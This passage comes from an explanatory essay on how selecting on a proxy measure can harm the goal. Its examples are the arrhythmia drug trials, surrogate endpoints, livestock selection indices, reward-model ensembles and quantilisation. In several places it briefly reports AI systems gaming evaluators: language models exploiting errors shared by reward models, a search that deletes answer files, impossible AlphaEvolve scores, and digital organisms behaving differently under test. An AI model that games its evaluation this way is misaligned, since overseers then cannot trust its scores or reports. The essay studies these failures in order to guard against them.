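1. Doctors enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms.
2. They gave each patient encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and checked with a portable heart monitor whether the extra beats stopped.
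3. They randomly assigned the patients who had responded to either the drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.
4. They counted the deaths.

*Preliminary report* (1989), the first publication of the results, reports that 1,727 of 2,309 patients responded. Only patients who responded entered the comparison, so all of them had already done well on the proxy. The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after an average of ten months per patient. The table shows the final count for these two drugs.

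| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) calls the difference in total deaths highly significant. The death rate was 8.3% with a drug and 3.5% with a placebo, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. These figures give a ratio of about 2.4, although Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate. The moricizine part of the trial continued until August 1991, when it too stopped early because of excess deaths.

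The drugs suppressed mild arrhythmias, yet more patients died of arrhythmia. The investigators could not explain how this happened. They also left open whether the result applied to other patients, such as those with severe symptoms.

### Why a good predictor can mislead

A drug can improve a measure that predicts survival and still kill people. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 similar patients do not.

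| | Patients with a regular heartbeat | Patients with an irregular heartbeat | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 3 of 300 die (1%) | 35 of 700 die (5%) | 38 |
| Drug | 48 of 800 die (6%) | 20 of 200 die (10%) | 68 |

The drug raises the number of patients with a regular heartbeat from 300 to 800. With or without the drug, patients with a regular heartbeat are less likely to die than the others. But the drug also raises everyone's risk of death by five percentage points through another effect, so 30 more people die overall.

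The Normal Hematocrit Trial, which Fleming and Powers describe, compared two doses of a drug that increases red blood cells in 1,233 patients with kidney failure. In both groups, patients with more red cells were less likely to die. The higher dose produced more red cells, but it also increased the rate of deaths and heart attacks by 30%, partly because it made blood clots more likely.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict test for a substitute measure. If a treatment has no effect on the goal, it should have no effect on the measure, and vice versa. In practice, this requires that the measure predict the goal and that

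P(death | measure, treatment) = P(death | measure).

Once we know a patient's measure, knowing which treatment they received should not change our estimate of their risk of death. The invented drug fails this test, because among patients with a regular heartbeat, 1% die without the drug and 6% die with it.

To see what the criterion achieves, let s be the share of patients with a regular heartbeat, and let p₁ and p₀ be the survival rates with a regular and an irregular one. If the treatment does not change p₁ or p₀, it changes survival by

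(p₁ − p₀)(s_drug − s_no drug).

This is positive whenever the measure predicts survival and the drug improves the measure. With the rates from the untreated group, the formula gives 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 20 lives saved per 1,000 patients. The drug instead causes 30 additional deaths per 1,000, because it does change p₁ and p₀.

The criterion is hard to meet. Prentice discusses a plan to compare breast cancer screening programmes by the number of advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to include every cancer with more than a minimal risk of killing the patient. It would also have to be narrow enough that earlier screening makes no difference to a woman's chances of survival once she has an advanced cancer, and these two requirements may well conflict.

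Prentice also points out that a measure can be suitable for comparing some treatments and not others. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a breeder's egg records may be reliable for hens in single cages but not for hens in shared ones.

### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* coined the term "surrogate paradox" for a case in which a treatment improves a measure and improving the measure improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) discusses the related case in which the measure and the outcome are strongly correlated.

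Side effects are an obvious cause of the surrogate paradox, but it can also occur when a drug affects survival only through the measure. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats a constructed example about arrhythmia drugs, converted here to 1,000 patients. Fragile patients survive 98% of the time with a regular heartbeat and never without one. Robust patients survive 99% of the time with a regular heartbeat and 98% without one.

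| | Regular heartbeat, no drug | Regular heartbeat, drug | Survivors, no drug | Survivors, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 fragile patients | 294 | 237 | 288 | 232 |
| 700 robust patients | 14 | 693 | 686 | 693 |
| All | 308 | 930 | 974 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of patients with a regular heartbeat, and a regular heartbeat raises the average patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. But nearly all the improvement is in patients who hardly need it, while 57 fragile patients lose the regular heartbeat that kept them alive. Fragility is a confounder that nobody in the example has measured.

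Yin and colleagues derive a condition that rules out the paradox if treatment is assigned at random and works only through the measure. The measure's average effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold, which researchers can calculate from past data on the standard treatment and from the new treatment's effect on the measure. In the example, the threshold is about 37 percentage points and the actual effect is 30, so the condition correctly does not rule out the paradox. The condition is useful because the new trial does not have to count deaths, but an earlier study must have counted them, and researchers must know how strongly the measure affects survival.

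Prentice's criterion would also expose the problem in this example. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, 97% survive without the drug and 10% with it. But researchers can only discover this by recording who dies, which they hoped to avoid. Even a measure that meets the criterion may not cause the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the criterion ignores common causes, and that comparing patients who happen to have the same measure differs from setting the measure by experiment.

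Fleming and Powers prefer evidence from many randomised trials, which shows whether treatments that improve the measure more also improve the outcome more. The article *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a correlation between the measure and the outcome in individual patients isn't enough, because a treatment might be toxic in proportion to the good it does through the measure. Improving the measure might then not lengthen anybody's life.

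For blood pressure, this evidence came from trials with 500,000 patients in total. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks less well, and on heart failure poorly. So even a well-tested proxy is only good for some goals.

### Measuring the goal on a sample kept out of selection

Outside medicine, too, the most direct check is to measure the goal in some of the selected candidates without using the results to choose among them. The archery club does this when its winner shoots a second time. Her luck in the second session did not affect her selection, so the new score is an unbiased estimate of her skill.

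The comparison group matters as much as the sample. The dairy farmer's chosen cows were healthier than the rest of the herd every year, even as the whole herd's health declined. If she had also kept an unselected line of cows, as Muir did with his hens, she would have seen the health gap between the two lines grow by 0.8 each generation.

If the goal is expensive to measure, measuring it on a small random sample can correct the average of a large set of proxy scores. Suppose a reward model gives 10,000 answers an average score of 7.0, and people rate a random 200 of them 0.8 lower on average than the model does. The corrected estimate is 6.2. Its precision depends mostly on how much the difference between the human and model scores varies across answers. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1 and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the corrected estimate is about as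 precise as the average of 800 human ratings alone.

This check can detect luck, overfitting, side effects and exploits without anyone guessing which is present. But it easily misses small or rare harms. By the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs about 370 patients per group to detect an increase in deaths from 3.5% to 8.3%, and about 23,000 per group to detect an increase from 3.5% to 4%. If 300 randomly chosen programs all work properly, as many as 1% of the others could still be faulty.

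A held-out sample also becomes less reliable as it is reused for selection. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good programs on the same held-out problems, where chance moves each result by about 2 percentage points, and publishes the best result. On average, that result will be 3.7 points too high. Because the team used the sample to select the program, it needs a new sample to estimate how well the program performs.

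### Changing the proxy on purpose

Held-out measurements may show that the goal is falling, but not why. An experimenter can learn more by changing the proxy in a random half of the cases and measuring the goal in both halves, as in the arrhythmia trial. For example, a developer who suspects that a reward model favours length could pad half of a set of answers and ask people which answers they find more useful.

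This check detects a proxy that doesn't cause the goal, such as the barometer. A proxy that fails can still be useful for prediction. Pushing the needle doesn't change the weather, but the family can still consult the barometer before a picnic. Failure matters when people intend to change the proxy, or when repeated selection will change it.

Passing the test is not conclusive either, because the result may depend on how the experimenter changed the proxy. Statins improve blood lipids and prevent heart attacks. Adding torcetrapib, a drug from another class, to a statin improved patients' lipids further, but more of them died than on the statin alone, possibly because torcetrapib raised their blood pressure. Similarly, if a nail factory increases its output by adding machines, the result doesn't show what would happen if it used smaller moulds instead.

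A proxy can also mislead because of when it is measured. In a comparison of two drugs that dissolve blood clots, 51% of patients on reteplase had good blood flow in their arteries an hour after treatment, compared with 37% on alteplase. But in a trial with 15,000 patients, death rates were about equal (7.43% and 7.22%). Fleming and Powers note that at 30 minutes, alteplase had been ahead by 39% to 27%. An experiment that changes the proxy at only one moment could miss the period that matters.

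Another way to test a proxy is to improve the goal and see whether the proxy improves too. In patients with a rare immune disease, interferon reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures of bacterial killing that researchers had considered using as their main result. If they had used those measures, they would probably have rejected a good treatment. A proxy that misses good candidates can do as much harm as one that rewards bad candidates, though people tend to look for the second problem.

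The main limitation of these experiments is that they require changing one thing at a time. That was impossible with the wild snow voles, so the best substitute was to compare genetic and phenotypic gradients. Crome applies a similar idea to reward models by training them on answers that differ in one quality.

### Tracking the gap as selection strengthens

Both checks apply only to the current strength of selection. A proxy that works when we choose the best of ten may fail when we choose the best of 10,000, so it is worth measuring the goal at several strengths.

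For best-of-n, this takes fewer measurements than one might expect. Suppose we have N candidates, ranked by proxy from the highest down, and we measure the goal for all of them. In a random group of n, the candidate ranked i wins if it is in the group and no higher-ranked candidate is. The probability of this is

C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One set of measurements therefore gives an estimate for every n up to N. For example, suppose four answers have goal values of 4, 7, 5 and 2, in order from the highest proxy score to the lowest.

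| Answers to choose from (n) | Expected goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 |

Choosing the better-scoring of two answers gives better results than choosing the best-scoring of four. With only four measurements, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the same calculation works with thousands.

The warning sign of a failing metric is that progress on the goal levels off or reverses. A growing gap between proxy and goal is not in itself a reason to stop selecting on the proxy. In the archery club, the gap grew with the number of archers, but so did the winner's skill.

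Measuring the goal repeatedly at different strengths of selection can show where more selection becomes harmful, without a theory of the cause. But the strongest selection takes the most resources to test, and the measurements cannot reveal a sudden break beyond the tested range. Gao and colleagues could extrapolate their curve because the decline was smooth, but such a curve would not predict when a search will discover how to delete the answer files. Candidates may also behave differently under test, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

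### Stopping early and selecting less strictly

Once we know roughly when selecting on the proxy stops improving the goal, we can stop there. Machine-learning engineers routinely do this by measuring a model's performance on examples they left out of its training, and ending the training when that performance starts to get worse.

The stopping point doesn't have to be exact if the peak is broad. In the illustrative best-of-n curve for reward models, choosing from 1,000 answers instead of the ideal 150 lost only about 5% of the gain.

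Noise makes it harder to recognise the peak. Suppose the goal rises by 0.02 between checks, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. The next reading then has a 44% chance of being lower even though the goal is still rising. Engineers therefore often wait for several poor readings in a row before stopping, at the risk of continuing past the peak.

Early stopping can only preserve gains that selection has already made. If the goal declines from the first round, as the health of the dairy herd did, it is better not to select on the proxy at all.

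Keeping a larger fraction of candidates in each round can also limit the damage. It helps when extreme scores are mostly errors. When luck strongly affects scores, it can even speed up progress, as Talyigás and colleagues showed for selection over many generations.

But milder selection doesn't resolve a conflict between the proxy and the goal. If the farmer chooses parents whose yield is 1 unit above the herd's average instead of 2, the herd gains 0.2 in yield and loses 0.4 in health per generation, half as much as before. Raising yield by 4 units takes 20 generations instead of 10, and the herd still loses 8 units of health. Milder selection only gives the farmer more time, which helps if she uses it to check on her cows.

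### Selecting on several traits

If a breeder knows that selection on yield harms something else, she can include that trait in the score. A selection index is a weighted sum of several traits, and animal breeders have a standard method for choosing the weights. With P and G as in the breeder's equation for several traits, and a as the list of what one unit of each trait is worth, the best weights are

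b = P⁻¹Ga.

Suppose a farmer cares about yield and fertility, and one unit of fertility is worth two of yield. We measure each trait in standard deviations and assume the measured traits are uncorrelated among the cows. The heritability of yield is 0.3 and that of fertility is 0.1, and their genetic covariance is −0.1, so genes for high yield tend to reduce fertility. The formula gives both traits the same weight, 0.1. Fertility is worth twice as much, but selection changes it less easily. The table shows the change in one generation if the parents are one standard deviation above average on whatever the farmer selects for.

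| Selection on | Yield | Fertility | Value (yield + 2 × fertility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Fertility | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Yield + fertility | +0.14 | 0 | +0.14 |

Selecting on the index produces about 40% more value than selecting on either trait alone, and fertility no longer declines. But an index protects only the traits it contains. Suppose a unit of leg strength is also worth two units of yield, and leg strength has a genetic covariance of −0.1 with yield and none with fertility. Selecting on the index would then reduce the cows' leg strength by 0.07 per generation, which would cancel the whole gain.

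The weights also depend on estimates that can be wrong, and selection changes the genetic covariances. Adding traits therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and in the Soay sheep it made one forecast worse.

### Changing and combining evaluators

A search has less opportunity to exploit an evaluator that keeps changing, which is why examiners write new questions each year. But a new test can have the same weakness as the old one, and changing tests makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

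Using several evaluators works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose 1% of candidates are good and always pass, and each evaluator wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. With one evaluator, about half of those who pass are bad. If candidates must pass two evaluators whose mistakes are independent, only about 1% of those who pass are bad. But if the evaluators share a flaw, so that 0.2% of bad candidates pass both, about 17% of those who pass are bad.

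In 2023 Thomas Coste and three colleagues tested this remedy on reward models, in an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues' work. They trained several proxies from different random starting points and scored each answer cautiously, for example by the lowest score any proxy gave. This almost eliminated the decline in the goal in best-of-n. It also reduced the decline in reinforcement learning, where adding a small penalty for divergence prevented the rest.

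Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, finding that combining reward models reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because language models learned to exploit errors that all the reward models shared. Reward models that differed in their pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) worked better together than ones that differed only in the final stage. Both results fit the arithmetic above, since the benefit of combining reward models depends on how independent their mistakes are.

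### Quantilisation

Unlike the remedies described so far, quantilisation can be used without any idea of how the proxy fails. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2016. It starts from a trusted distribution, a source of candidates that are usually acceptable, such as the plans careful engineers would draw up. It then ranks these candidates by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest scorer.

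Let D(x) be the probability of candidate x in the trusted distribution, and Q(x) its probability under quantilisation. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so drawing from it alone makes each of its members 1/q times as likely as before. All other candidates get a probability of zero. For every candidate, therefore,

Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be the harm that candidate x would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all candidates gives

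E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(x)c(x) = E_D[c]/q.

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if we drew from the trusted distribution without selection. The proof makes no assumption about which candidates are harmful. In the worst case, all the harmful ones are in the top fraction q, and expected harm equals the bound.

The next table assumes that one trusted candidate in 10,000 is disastrous and that proxy scores follow a normal distribution.

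| Fraction to draw from | Average proxy score (standard deviations) | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| Top 0.01% | 4.0 | 100% |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible risk by ten but raises the proxy by less than the step before, so someone who fears a disaster has good reason to stop near the top.

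Best-of-n has a similar bound. A candidate can win only if it is one of the n draws, so its probability of winning is at most n times D(x), its probability of being picked in a single draw. With n = 100, expected harm is at most 100 times the original level, the same bound as for quantilisation with a top-1% cutoff. But quantilisation achieves a better proxy score on average, because its average draw is at the top 0.5% mark of the trusted distribution, while the average best-of-100 winner is at the top 1.0% mark.

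The guarantee limits harm but doesn't ensure any benefit. If the proxy is unrelated to the goal, a draw from the top 1% is no better than any other. The guarantee also weakens quickly when selection is repeated. Suppose a program builds a plan in five steps and draws from the top 10% at each step. A complete plan can then become 10⁵ times as likely as in the trusted distribution, so a plan that careful engineers would produce once in a million times might appear once in ten. Drawing once from the top 10% of complete plans avoids this. Cumulative selection has the same problem, and mutation adds candidates that the trusted distribution never contained.

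In 2019 Ryan Carey tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, moving a one-legged robot and playing pinball. In each task, a program could raise its proxy reward without doing what the designer intended. Quantilisation, using demonstrations as the trusted distribution, outperformed the alternatives. Carey built these versions of the tasks to study the problem, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would help. He also noted that if the proxy underestimates good performance, pure imitation or pure optimisation offers a better guarantee.

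### When nobody can measure the goal

Quantilisation limits expected harm to 1/q times the average harm in the trusted distribution, so the bound is reassuring only if that average is known to be small. People may know this from experience if the distribution consists of things they have done for decades. A new kind of plan or drug has no such record, so the bound on its harm is unknown.

Some warning signs don't require measuring the goal. A proven upper limit exposed AlphaEvolve's impossible scores, and Krcah could see his poles toppling. Disagreement between evaluators also shows that at least one of them is wrong. But these signs reveal only errors that somebody can recognise. Nobody would notice a false score just below the limit, and evaluators that share a flaw will agree.

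Asking people to judge the results may only replace one proxy with another. A reader can say which of two medical answers seems better without knowing which treatment works. Someone would have to follow patients to find out, and their outcomes might become clear years after the developers finish training the model.

Relying on a proxy can remove the measurements that would expose its failure. Fleming and Powers point out that trials with substitute measures appeal to researchers because they are smaller and shorter, but they also collect less evidence about side effects. American regulators approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, because it reduced relapses in short trials. Doctors later discovered that it could cause an often fatal brain infection. Whether this risk was acceptable depended on how well the drug prevented permanent disability, which the trials had not measured.
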